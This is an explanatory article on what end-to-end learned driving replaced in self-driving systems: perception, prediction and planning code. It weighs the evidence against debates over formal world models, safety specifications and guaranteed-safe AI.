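# What end-to-end driving replaced: world models, planners or safety specifications

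## The parts of a driving system and the dispute about them

A self-driving system consists of the sensors, computers and software that steer, accelerate and brake a car in place of a human driver. For about two decades, most developers built these systems as a modular stack, a chain of separate programs that each do one job and pass the result to the next. In the 2020s, many began to replace the chain with large neural networks that learn from recorded driving to turn camera images into driving decisions. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, put the turning point in 2024, when Tesla released version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network.

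People now cite the move to end-to-end driving in a wider argument about AI safety. Some researchers want to use explicit mathematical models of the world to prove that AI systems are safe. Sceptics reply that engineers tried the explicit approach in driving, and that learning worked better. Judging that reply requires knowing what the parts of a driving system do.

### A braking car in the modular stack

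Suppose a car is driving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) on a straight road, 30 metres behind another car at the same speed, and the driver in front brakes. Cameras record the brake lights, radar measures the distance and how quickly it shrinks, and on many cars lidar also measures distance, using laser pulses. Perception software turns these signals into a scene representation, the car's internal picture of its surroundings, which here might hold the entry "car, own lane, 30 metres ahead, slowing". Prediction software then forecasts the next few seconds. If it forecasts steady braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car in front is predicted to stop after four seconds, having travelled 40 metres.

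The planner then chooses the path and speed the car will follow. *Autonomy 2.0* (Jain, Del Pero and colleagues, 2021), written by four developers of self-driving cars at Lyft, described how planners usually worked at the time. Engineers wrote a cost function, a formula that penalises each candidate path for things like harsh acceleration, closeness to other vehicles and broken traffic rules, and the planner searched for the path with the lowest total. It had to weigh the discomfort of braking hard at once against the risk of getting too close by waiting. If the planner chooses to brake at 5 metres per second squared after a one-second delay, the car stops after 60 metres, 10 metres short of the bumper in front. Control software then translates the plan into brake and steering commands.

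Most of what engineers wrote by hand was in the planner. According to Jain and colleagues, by 2021 neural networks already handled most of perception and were taking over prediction, while planning still ran on rules. When a test drive exposed a planning error, engineers added terms or weights to the cost function, and moving to a new city could take person-years of re-tuning.

Splitting the work this way lets engineers debug or replace one module without touching the others. The weak points are the interfaces between modules. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers tune perception modules for detection scores that are only loosely related to good planning, and that planners work from simplified summaries that omit information the sensors captured. For example, if the object list has no field for brake lights, the planner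 receives no information about them, even when they are clearly visible in the camera image.

### What "end-to-end" covers

Guan and colleagues call a system end-to-end when training optimises the whole mapping from driving inputs to outputs for the final action or plan. They rightly call the term overloaded, because it covers designs that have little in common.

The simplest design maps camera pixels directly to steering. At the chipmaker NVIDIA, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, collected about 72 hours of human driving and used the lane-keeping parts to train a network of roughly 250,000 parameters. The network produced a steering command for each camera image, and training reduced the squared difference between that command and the human driver's. The team did not label lane markings or road edges, and they wanted to avoid writing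 a collection of "if, then, else" rules. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the network steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns. A much smaller network called ALVINN had already steered a car on public roads in work from 1989. The NVIDIA network had no output for the brake, so the braking car was outside its task.

Other end-to-end systems keep the traditional modules but train them together. UniAD, a research system from 2023, has modules for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction inside one network. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) describes how learned "queries" connect these modules and a small planner at the end outputs waypoints, the points through which the car should pass. Training can use errors in the planned path to correct perception. For example, if the plan is poor because the system misjudged the speed of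 the car in front, training can correct that misjudgment. UniAD's developers validated it only in open-loop tests, which compare planned paths with recorded drives, so the plan never affects what happens next.

The newest family, vision-language-action models, joins a network trained on images and text to a component that outputs driving actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the forms this output can take: waypoints, a profile of speed and curvature, direct steering and pedal commands, or text. One example, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), takes input from several cameras and a record of the car's recent motion. It writes a short chain of reasoning, which might name the slowing car ahead as the reason for braking, and then outputs 64 waypoints at ten per second, a little over six seconds of driving. NVIDIA reported 25% fewer close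 encounters and a 35% lower rate of leaving the road in simulation. The model still uses some textbook mechanics, since it represents the path as accelerations and curvatures, which a simple equation of vehicle motion relates to positions.

End-to-end training usually leaves out vehicle control, too. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Planning* that training typically stops at the planned path, which a conventional hand-tuned controller then follows. Their own system extends learning to the controller by adding to the training loop an explicit physical model of how the vehicle responds to throttle, brake and steering. It scored 86.7 on Bench2Drive, a simulated driving benchmark, 3.3 points above a widely used leading method.

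### What a safety guarantee needs

The researchers on the other side of the dispute start instead by asking how anyone could be confident that an AI system will not cause harm. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing cannot give enough confidence when the stakes are high. A million safe test miles suggest a failure rate below one per million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Human drivers, for example, may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they get used to them.

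The authors therefore ask for a guarantee with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states, with the same precision, which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it fails to.

All three fit into the braking example. The world model could contain two bounds: the car in front never brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared, and the car behind holds its speed for at most one second before braking at 5. The specification could be that the two cars never touch. The verifier then checks whether the gap is long enough. Braking at the limit, the car in front covers 25 metres before stopping, while the car behind needs 60, so the gap at the start must exceed 35 metres and the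 30-metre gap fails. A driver in front who brakes more gently is always further down the road than one who brakes at the limit, so this calculation covers every case the model allows. If the world model had capped the front car's braking at 5 instead of 8, any gap over 20 metres would have passed. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the specification that the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, relies on bounds like these.

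A proof "relative to the world model" may not hold in reality if the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% for a hundred steps.

The planner is separate from these components. In the example, it is whatever chose to brake at 5 after one second, and the proof is about that choice. If a neural network that brakes in the same way replaces a hand-written planner, the bounds, the no-contact rule and the arithmetic still hold. Dalrymple and colleagues use a self-driving car as one of their examples and group perception, prediction, planning and control under "AI system", their term for the thing that needs the guarantee. Their framework does not depend on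 how that system was produced.

The planner's cost function is similar to a safety specification. It is a formula for which outcomes are better or worse, and the same example allows cost functions among the rules of a specification. But it is used differently. A planner ranks paths with the formula and takes the best-ranked one, even when every available path is unacceptable, and the ranking proves nothing about what the driver in front might do.

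### Three things called a "world model"

The vocabulary causes more confusion than the planner does, because people who build driving systems also say "world model" and usually mean something else.

In *The Safety Shell* (2023), Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues use the term for onboard software that fuses sensor signals, detects objects, forecasts their motion and models the road, all before motion planning begins. This covers both scene representation and prediction. *Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles Using a Hierarchical Behavior-Based Arbitration Scheme* (2020) describes a similar "environment model" containing a map, the planned route, the car's own motion and the detected objects. For the braking car, the model estimates where the other vehicle is now and where it will probably go. Any error in this estimate carries over to a proof based on it. Hanselaar and colleagues note that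 a certifiably safe path is safe only with respect to the objects the system has observed.

More often now, "world model" means a learned simulator, a neural network that generates what would happen next in traffic. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) gives a common form:

p(oₜ₊₁ | o≤ₜ, a≤ₜ, c)

This is the probability of the next observation, given the observations and the car's actions so far and any extra conditions c that the user sets. Sampling from it repeatedly produces a synthetic drive. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) announced a system of this type, the Waymo World Model. One demonstration begins with a real event and continues in generated camera and lidar images while Waymo's software avoids a vehicle going the wrong way. Given the braking car, a learned simulator could generate a thousand different endings for training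 a planner. These models are mainly used for training and testing, but Guan and colleagues also describe systems that use them during the drive to score candidate paths by their simulated consequences.

A formal world model, in Dalrymple and colleagues' sense, sets out which behaviours are possible, so that a proof can cover all of them together. The limit "never harder than 8 metres per second squared" is a very small formal world model. A thousand simulated outcomes without a crash are a thousand passed tests, and the simulator may never have generated the harmful outcome. The distinction between formal models and learned simulators is not strict. Dalrymple and colleagues expect a formal model for driving to be partly learned from data and partly written by experts, and they place a "trained black-box world simulator" at Level 1 on their scale of world models, which runs from 0 (no world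 model) to 5.

The survey *World Models* (2026) found that machine-learning researchers have no generally accepted definition of "world model" either. It proposed separating models that forecast the results of actions from simulators that only generate realistic footage. Belonging to either group does not show that a model could support a proof.

### The bitter lesson

The argument against formal world models draws on *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton. Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation win in the end, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. In chess, a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, dismaying researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Some twenty years later, programs that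 combined search with learning from self-play succeeded at Go. In a speech-recognition competition that the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed features such as edges.

Sutton sees the same sequence in all four fields. Researchers build their knowledge into a system, which helps in the short term, but the gains later level off and the built-in knowledge even holds back progress. A breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, scaling up search and learning. Driving is not one of his examples, but the things he wants researchers to stop building in include "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents", which is a fair description of a modular stack's object list. Jain and colleagues argued similarly about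 cars in 2021, blaming slow progress on hand-engineering and proposing to turn planning and simulation into data problems as well.

The objection is that hand-written driving code was an explicit, expert-built approach to a hard problem in the physical world, and it lost to networks that learned from data. Formal world models are also explicit and expert-built, so on this view they will lose in the same way.

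## Perception and the car's internal picture of the scene

Neural networks already handled most perception when developers began adopting end-to-end driving, so little hand-written perception code was left to remove. The shift mostly changed how perception passes its results to the rest of the system.

### What perception passed to the planner

A modular perception system outputs a list of objects, each with a class, a position and a speed, and tracks each object's identity over time. It also outputs the lanes and the free space, meaning the ground the car can drive on. A localisation program works out where the car is, usually on a high-definition (HD) map, a detailed survey of the road made in advance. Nebot and Berrio Perez note that such maps reduce the work that onboard perception has to do.

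Hu, Yang and colleagues report in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023) that most companies ran a separate model for each of these tasks, while products from Mobileye, Tesla and NVIDIA used one shared image network with several task-specific outputs. In the CVPR'23 WAD Keynote (2023), the year before version 12 of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy covered learned models of lanes and objects, as well as occupancy networks, which estimate which parts of the surrounding space are filled.

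Most of the hand-written code that remained in perception surrounded the networks. Engineers wrote rules for matching detections from one frame to the next and for clustering occupied space into separate vehicles, and they set thresholds for what to pass on. *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024), a study from NVIDIA Research, identifies this thresholding and filtering as a source of lost information. If the threshold is 50%, for example, a detector that puts the chance of a car at 40% passes on nothing about it.

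Learning did not clearly beat these rules at tracking. Hu and colleagues concede that their learned tracker, which scored 0.359 on a standard measure of tracking accuracy, was still worse than Immortal Tracker, which uses elaborate matching rules and scored 0.378. The case for joint training was that it would improve the planned path, even if some perception scores fell slightly.

### UniAD, from camera images to a path

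UniAD, Hu and colleagues' system, starts with images from several cameras around the car. One part of the network extracts visual features, and another projects them onto a bird's-eye-view grid, which represents the surroundings from above. A common grid size is 200 by 200 cells, each half a metre wide. Each cell holds learned numbers whose meanings no engineer specifies.

Further modules extract information from the grid with queries, which are also sets of learned numbers. Each track query represents one object. Some of these queries detect new objects and then track them through later frames until they disappear. Map queries represent lanes, dividers and crossings. A motion module combines the track and map queries to forecast several possible paths for every road user, with one extra query for the car itself. An occupancy module forecasts which cells will be filled at each future step,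 and by which road user.

The planner takes the car's own query, adds a navigation command (left, right or straight on), consults the grid again and outputs waypoints. A hand-written optimiser then adjusts them during the drive by minimising

cost(τ) = λ₁‖τ − τ̂‖² + λ₂ Σₜ D(τₜ, Ôₜ)

τ̂ is the network's path, τ is the adjusted path and Ôₜ is the forecast occupancy at time t. The first term keeps the adjusted path close to the network's path. The second grows as a waypoint gets closer to occupied cells, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two terms. This is a small cost function like those engineers wrote for modular planners, and it works only because the network outputs an occupancy map.

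In UniAD, the braking car is a track query, which the network learns to decode into a box with a position by training on labelled boxes. The object list therefore still exists, but the planner no longer depends on it alone. Hu and colleagues describe cases in which the tracker missed an object or got its heading badly wrong, but the planned path was still reasonable. This helps the driving, but it also means that a plan can depend on information missing from the list, so someone who checks the plan against the list may be checking it against the wrong scene.

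### Whether the intermediate tasks help the planner

Hu and colleagues retrained UniAD with different sets of tasks. They tested each version on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives.

| Tasks in training | Average distance from the human path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| Planning, tracking, mapping and motion forecasts | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| The same plus occupancy forecasts | 1.004 m | 0.430% |
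| All tasks, as separate outputs of a shared network | 1.154 m | 0.941% |

Most of the fall in collisions came with the occupancy forecasts, though some of it may be due to the optimiser, which needs those forecasts to run. In another test, the optimiser cut the collision rate at three seconds from 1.39% to 1.05%. The last row is a control in which the network learned the same tasks, but without the connections that carry their results to the planner. It did worse than the network that learned planning alone, so adding perception tasks to the training was not enough to improve the plan.

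The scoring behind these figures had serious faults. Weng and colleagues found that it gave even the human drivers' own recorded paths a collision rate of 0.38%. It ignored which way the car was facing and used too coarse a grid, and correcting both brought the figure to zero. *Is Ego Status All You Need* (2024) raised another problem by showing that a small network given only the car's own motion, without camera images, matched the leading systems on these tests. Most recorded driving goes straight ahead, so continuing as before is usually a good guess. On turns and lane changes alone, Weng and colleagues measured a collision rate of 0.94% for a similar network without cameras, compared with 0.15% for UniAD.

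Using the corrected scoring, they again tested UniAD with parts removed and got a partly different result. Removing the optimiser and the link from mapping to motion forecasts lowered the collision rate from 0.40% to 0.13%. The optimiser, which had helped in the original tests, often produced zigzag paths near other objects.

Next they cut the remaining link to the planner, which then worked from the grid alone, but they still trained the grid on every task. This version had a collision rate of 0.20%. Leaving occupancy forecasts out of the training raised it to 0.64%, and leaving out motion forecasts raised it to 0.60%. Leaving out mapping did not increase collisions, but it raised the rate of waypoints in the wrong lane from 1.2% to 3.0%. Training on these tasks therefore improves the grid even when the planner never receives their outputs. The car can switch the tasks off while driving,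 and with them off, the final system, PARA-Drive, ran 2.77 times as fast as UniAD.

One comparison from the same study comes close to measuring how much the old interface hurt planning. The planner's collision rate was 0.97% when it received finished bounding boxes instead of the grid, and 0.14% when it received the queries behind those boxes. The boxes and queries came from the same motion module, so the gap reflects the information lost when a network's output is reduced to boxes. This is better evidence against the fixed interface than against hand-written perception, since a network produced the boxes too. But all of these tests were open-loop.

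### Keeping, thinning out and dropping perception

Later designs differ in how much explicit perception they keep. *Perception in Plan* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes VeteranAD, which keeps much of it. The system decodes a labelled map of the road and boxes for the surrounding objects, calculates the distances from those objects to points along each candidate path, and passes the distances to the planner. VeteranAD scored 90.2 on the NAVSIM benchmark, against 83.4 for UniAD. NAVSIM uses recorded drives and combines collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress into one score.

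Other systems keep less of this structure. *AutoE2E* (2026) retains the bird's-eye-view grid but drops UniAD's tracking, mapping and occupancy tasks, and adds a task that reconstructs the route. *Drive-JEPA* (2026) replaces detection and mapping, which take a lot of computation, with narrower predictions. For each waypoint on a proposed path, it predicts whether the point is on the road, whether it is on the route, and how likely a collision is there. The network has to learn something about nearby objects to make these predictions, but it does not have to list them.

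"Perception-free" planners go furthest. *NTR* (2026) defines them as planners that drop the auxiliary perception tasks and plan directly from image features. The name is misleading, because the network still has to process the camera images. *GGDriver* (2026) also drops the bird's-eye-view grid and instead examines the parts of the image that lie along each candidate path.

In 2025, dropping perception tasks still appeared to hurt performance. *PRIX* (2025) scored only 70.4 on NAVSIM when it trained on planning alone, and the score rose as its developers added object detection and segmentation, the labelling of image regions. *MAP* (2025) found that removing some modules from an earlier system made surprisingly little difference. Its own design, which had fewer modules, stayed close to the human path but had a relatively high collision rate, which its developers attributed mainly to the missing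 tracking, motion and occupancy modules.

Large pretrained vision networks have since made the labels less important. *DriveZero* (2026) combines features from four such networks, including one that outlines objects and one that estimates depth, and uses no detection, segmentation, lane or depth labels of its own. It scored 94.8 on NAVSIM, level with the human driver. But its planner also learned from a teacher trained by reinforcement learning, so the score does not isolate the effect of dropping perception labels.

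Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*. They trained one planner to match its internal features to those of five pretrained networks in turn, with and without perception labels. On a newer version of the NAVSIM score, removing the labels barely changed the best result, which went from 89.3 to 89.1, but the worst result fell from 88.8 to 86.4. Perception labels now seem to protect against a poor choice of pretrained network. On these scores, a developer who chooses well has little reason to pay people to draw boxes.

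These projects often still use an explicit representation of the scene in training and testing. *TerraTransfer++* (2026), from the software company Applied Intuition, first trains a driving policy in a simulator that represents traffic as geometric shapes, then trains a network that works from images to reproduce what the policy has learned. NAVSIM supplies labelled boxes and HD maps with its recordings, so researchers can count collisions for a planner that has no object list of its own, though a car on a public road has no such labels.

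### What Waymo and Tesla keep

Waymo has moved towards larger learned models without adopting a single network. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the industry once used separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and tell when a light changed. It calls the result "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale. Waymo now uses fewer, larger models and relies on data rather than "brittle human priors" to determine what is relevant, which is close to Sutton's argument. But Waymo rejects a single black box, and the post describes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path.

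One large model can replace many small ones and still produce a readable list of objects, as Waymo's research model EMMA shows. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's description of EMMA, which is built on Google's Gemini model. EMMA takes raw camera data and outputs planned trajectories, perceived objects and elements of the road layout.

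Waymo also still uses HD maps, though they are now one input among several. It calls them a "prior", an initial expectation that the car combines with what its sensors detect. The maps help in poor visibility and on complicated roads, and they free computing power for anything new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. Waymo says learned software keeps the maps up to date. The company still uses this expert-designed description of the road even though it argues for replacing human priors with data.

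Tesla has removed more. According to *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), a page on a talk by Elluswamy, Full Self-Driving uses cameras and no radar, lidar or HD maps. Teslarati reports that it does use ordinary navigation maps and data on the car's own motion. The same report describes a tool that reconstructs the scene in 3D within milliseconds, including moving objects, and presents it as a way to make the network interpretable and testable. So Tesla, the company most closely associated with end-to-end driving, still builds explicit pictures of the scene, at least for its engineers.

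### When there is no object list

Losing the object list matters most to anyone who wants to apply a safety rule from outside the network. Checking the 35-metre minimum gap from the braking example requires the distance to the car in front and both cars' speeds. A perception-free planner outputs only waypoints for its own car. These can show that the car is slowing down, but not whether the vehicle ahead is 30 metres away or 50.

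The partial substitutes do not solve this. A collision probability like the one Drive-JEPA estimates gives no distance to put into the braking formula. A written explanation from a vision-language-action model does not provide one either, since it might mention a slowing car without giving its distance.

Developers can restore the list by running perception alongside the planner. Weng and colleagues suggest this for PARA-Drive, whose perception modules can run at a reduced rate, or only when needed for a safety check or a display. The list can then be used to check the plan against the scene, but it does not explain the plan, because the planner does not use the modules' outputs.

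Such a list is only as accurate as the perception system that produces it. Hu and colleagues report a recall of 47% on nuScenes for UniAD's camera-based tracker and 48% for Immortal Tracker, meaning that each found just under half of the labelled objects. Lidar and radar help because they measure distance directly, although software still has to work out which reflections come from the car in front. A car with only cameras has to estimate the gap from images, so the distance used in the safety rule is itself the output of a neural network.

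## Prediction and planning code

Learned networks replaced more hand-written code in prediction and planning than in any other part of the driving system. It is harder to tell whether the networks drive better than the code they replaced, because companies rarely publish comparisons of the two on the same car. Most of the public evidence comes from simulators.

### How a hand-written planner chooses a path

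*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) introduced PDM-Closed, a simple rule-based planner built for the nuPlan simulator. The simulator is based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. It gives every planner a detailed map and the exact position and speed of each road user, so perception errors do not affect the results.

PDM-Closed searches the map for lanes that follow the route and takes their centre line as its basic path. It forecasts that all other road users will keep their current speed and direction for eight seconds. It then generates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions (on the centre line and one metre to either side).

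The speed along each candidate comes from the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from 2000 for following another car:

dv/dt = a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ is the target speed and s is the gap to the car in front. Engineers choose the acceleration limit a, the exponent δ and the safety margin s\*. On an empty road the last term disappears, and the car accelerates until it reaches the target speed. Behind another car, the last term grows quickly as the gap closes. Suppose the limit is 1 metre per second squared, the target speed is 25 metres per second, the exponent is 4 and the margin is 30 metres. A car travelling at 20 metres per second slows at 0.4 metres per second squared when the gap is 30 metres, and at 3.4 metres per second squared when the gap is 15 metres.

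PDM-Closed simulates four seconds of the car following each candidate path, scores the results and picks the best path. If even that path would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

The scoring is where engineers decide what good driving means. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, give a typical formula:

performance = (5 × progress + 7 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 14

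Each term runs from 0 to 1. The planner multiplies their weighted average by further scores for collisions, leaving the road and driving against traffic, so a zero on any of those scores rules the path out. Suppose the car in front is braking, and neither of two candidate paths hits it. Braking hard scores 0.6 for progress, 1 for time to collision and 0 for comfort, which gives 0.71. Coasting scores 1, 0.4 and 1, which gives 0.70, so the car brakes hard. If an engineer swapped the weights for progress and time to collision, coasting would win by 0.79 to 0.66. Such reversals seem to be rare, though. When Le Large and colleagues halved and doubled these two weights, their planner's average score on nuPlan changed by at most 0.33 points out of 100.

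Other textbook planners search for a path instead of picking one from a short list. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) divides them into two stages. The first stage plans the path. One method, hybrid A\*, tries short arcs that the car could steer and checks the car's full outline against obstacles. The second stage sets the car's speed and how far it deviates from that path. It may search a graph of distance against time that blocks off other vehicles' forecast positions, or optimise acceleration and steering over the next three seconds.

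None of these planners contains a formal world model. PDM-Closed makes a single forecast of what other road users will do, with no bound on its error. If the car in front has slowed to 15 metres per second, PDM-Closed predicts that it will travel another 60 metres in the next four seconds. If that car keeps braking at 5 metres per second squared, it will stop after 22.5 metres. The planner can correct its forecast at the next update, but nothing in the code establishes that the correction will come in time.

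### Why special cases pile up

For Tesla's older software, engineers wrote and updated hundreds of thousands of lines of C++ to apply driving rules to complex situations. Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, quoted in Greenspun (2023), lists some of these rules: stop at red lights, stay between the lane markers, and do not cross a double yellow line into oncoming traffic.

Each rule is sensible on its own, but the exceptions cause trouble. If a delivery van blocks the lane, the car has to cross the double yellow line, so the rule against crossing it needs an exception for blocked lanes. That exception needs its own exception, because a stationary van may only be waiting at a traffic light. To handle this case, Look's planners steer around stationary vehicles except any that are centred in the car's own lane and aligned with it.

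Every new rule can also interfere with the existing ones. A hundred rules form 4,950 pairs, and engineers cannot test all of them in every kind of traffic. Nebot and Berrio Perez call this the long-tail problem: the range of possible situations is effectively unlimited, and engineers can spend years on rare ones that human drivers handle intuitively.

PDM-Closed avoids the pile-up by leaving most manoeuvres out, which hurts its performance in unusual scenes. It cannot change lanes, and its candidate paths stay within a metre of the centre line. On interPlan, a set of 80 difficult nuPlan scenarios, Le Large and colleagues found that it scored 74 out of 100 for edging past parked vehicles, 9 for overtaking them and zero for getting around crashed cars.

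### Tesla's 300,000 lines

The best-known system in which learning replaced planning code is version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. In May 2023, Musk said the name was reserved for a version that was "end-to-end AI", which would take in images and output steering, braking and acceleration. That August he called vehicle control the last piece to convert and said the change would remove more than 300,000 lines of code, as Dnistran (2023) reported in *Tesla Working On “Final Piece Of The FSD AI Puzzle”*.

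Musk repeated the figure later that month during a livestreamed test drive. According to InsideEVs' *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*, he said version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ and "there's basically none of that in version 12". No line of code told the car to slow for speed bumps or leave room for cyclists. The car handled a roundabout well but nearly ran a red light before Musk intervened.

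Reports differ on how much code was left:

- Fortune (2024) wrote that version 12 did away with hand-written C++ commands entirely.
- Finxter, a programming blog, gave a figure of about 3,000 remaining lines for an early test version.
- Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving*, reported that only city driving changed over early in 2024. Highway driving ran on hand-written commands until the end of September.

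Hetzner's account, the most specific, implies that cars with version 12 still used the old planner on highways for months. The change was also more gradual than the line count suggests. Isaacson quotes the Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff describing an earlier stage in which the software chose a path by "also relying on a neural network". A longer extract in the forum thread *Cars that learn from humans* describes the network as a new layer on top of the rules.

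Musk's figure of 300,000 lines referred to what he called the "explicit control stack", the code that decided how the car should drive. He did not say what happened to separate safety functions such as automatic emergency braking, which can also operate when a person is driving. Tesla's release wording, which Chen quotes in *Tesla’s New FSD Beta Is a Make-or-Break Bet on AI*, describes "a single end-to-end neural network trained on millions of video clips", which also leaves this unclear. The figure is good evidence that Tesla replaced a large hand-written planner, but not that it removed every hand-written safeguard.

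The available performance figures also don't isolate the effect of switching highway driving to a network. In data from Tesla drivers, highway miles between critical interventions rose from 85 on version 12.5 to 724 on version 13.2. Hetzner points out that the 12.5 figure includes builds from before the highway switch, and that the improvement looks much more linear if the count starts after it. In city driving, the figure rose from 21 miles to 40, but removing the old city planner did not cause that improvement, because both versions already used a network there.

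### How a learned planner produces a path

Most learned planners start with imitation. Developers show the network recorded scenes and adjust its parameters until its paths match those of the human drivers. The network can learn habits that nobody has written down, such as merging politely, but it also learns bad ones. During the version 12 test drive, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy said only 0.5% of people come to a full stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had to train the car specially to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

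Reinforcement learning usually follows imitation learning. The network tries paths, receives a numerical reward for each result and becomes more likely to choose paths that score well. Nebot and Berrio Perez explain that imitation rewards similarity to a human driver, while reinforcement learning can reward safety directly and simulate situations that are too rare or dangerous to record.

*Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA's vision-language-action model from November 2025, uses both methods. Its language model processes images from two front cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, and writes about 40 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning. A second network, the action decoder, then produces the acceleration and curvature for each of the path's 64 steps.

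The decoder uses a technique called flow matching, which turns random numbers into a plan in a few steps. In training, developers mix a human driver's recorded actions a with random noise ε:

aₜ = t·a + (1 − t)·ε

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, ε, and at t = 1 it is the human's plan, a. The network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the plan, a − ε, given the images and the reasoning. While driving, it starts from fresh noise and takes five steps of size 0.2 in the predicted direction. Suppose one acceleration value starts at +2 and a human would have braked at −5. The right direction is −7, so each step subtracts 1.4 and the value becomes 0.6, −0.8, −2.2, −3.6 and then −5. A car braking at a constant 5 metres per second squared loses half a metre per second every tenth of a second. From 20 metres per second, it stops after 40 of the plan's 64 time steps.

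The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, including 70 to write the reasoning. The text influences the path but does not fully explain how the network chose it. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) examined a later model, Alpamayo-1.5-10B, in which the decoder reads the language model's internal state as well as the results of its reasoning. Removing the parts of the language model that mattered least for writing the text left the reasoning intact but made the path worse. A sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the path is sensible.

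### What Alpamayo-R1's tests establish

NVIDIA trained the model on recordings from a collection of 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries, then on 700,000 video segments with written reasoning. In the reinforcement learning stage, another AI model graded the reasoning from 0 to 5, and a rule-based program checked whether the path matched the text. A third reward penalised collisions, jerky motion and distance from the path the human drove. Collisions and jerkiness are standard terms in a hand-written planner's cost function, so part of that function has moved into training.

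NVIDIA tested the effect of each reward on a small version of the model, using recorded scenes:

| Training | Distance from human path | Reasoning grade | Reasoning matches path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for reasoning | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Plus reward for consistency | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Plus reward for safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

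When the developers rewarded only the reasoning, the explanations improved but matched the car's behaviour less often. The consistency reward fixed this mismatch, but close encounters fell most when the developers rewarded safety explicitly.

NVIDIA's headline percentages make the closed-loop results, in which the model's own decisions determine what it sees next, look more certain than they are. The results come from 75 difficult simulated scenarios of 20 seconds each. The 35% reduction in leaving the road is a fall from 17% of scenarios to 11%, with error margins of 3 and 2 points. The 25% reduction in close encounters is a fall from 4% to 3%, which is well within those same margins. Counting only the encounters that were the car's fault, the average distance between incidents barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.87 kilometres.

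The comparison also used two learned planners, one with written reasoning and one without, so it provides no evidence about hand-written code. In road tests, the model drove through city traffic without human intervention. NVIDIA gives no mileage for these tests, so they show that the model can run in a real car but not how often it fails.

### Causal confusion and the trouble with open-loop tests

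A planner that imitates people well can still drive badly. Small errors take the car to positions that no human driver in the recordings reached, such as too close to the kerb. The network has few examples of how to recover, so the errors grow. In one nuPlan scene, Dauner and colleagues' learned planner PDM-Open followed the human's lane closely in the open-loop test, then drifted off the road when it controlled the car.

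Causal confusion is a subtler failure, in which a network relies on something that accompanies the driver's action in the recordings but does not cause it. In most recorded moments of braking, the car was already braking a moment earlier. A network that receives its own recent speeds can therefore predict braking accurately by continuing what its car was doing, without learning to respond to the car in front. This works well in an open-loop test, where the recording supplies the start of each braking manoeuvre, but on the road the network has to start braking by itself.

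When Dauner and colleagues gave a simple version of PDM-Open two seconds of the car's past motion, its open-loop score rose from 69 to 72, but its closed-loop score in reacting traffic fell from 51 to 38. PlanCNN, the best learned planner in their closed-loop tests, received no information about the car's own motion, and they suggest this may be a reason for its success.

Labels for written reasoning can cause a similar problem. An annotator who watches a whole clip may attribute the driver's braking to a pedestrian who only appears afterwards, and the network then learns to give reasons it could not have observed. NVIDIA therefore had its annotators identify possible causes from the two seconds before a decision, and only then label what the driver did next.

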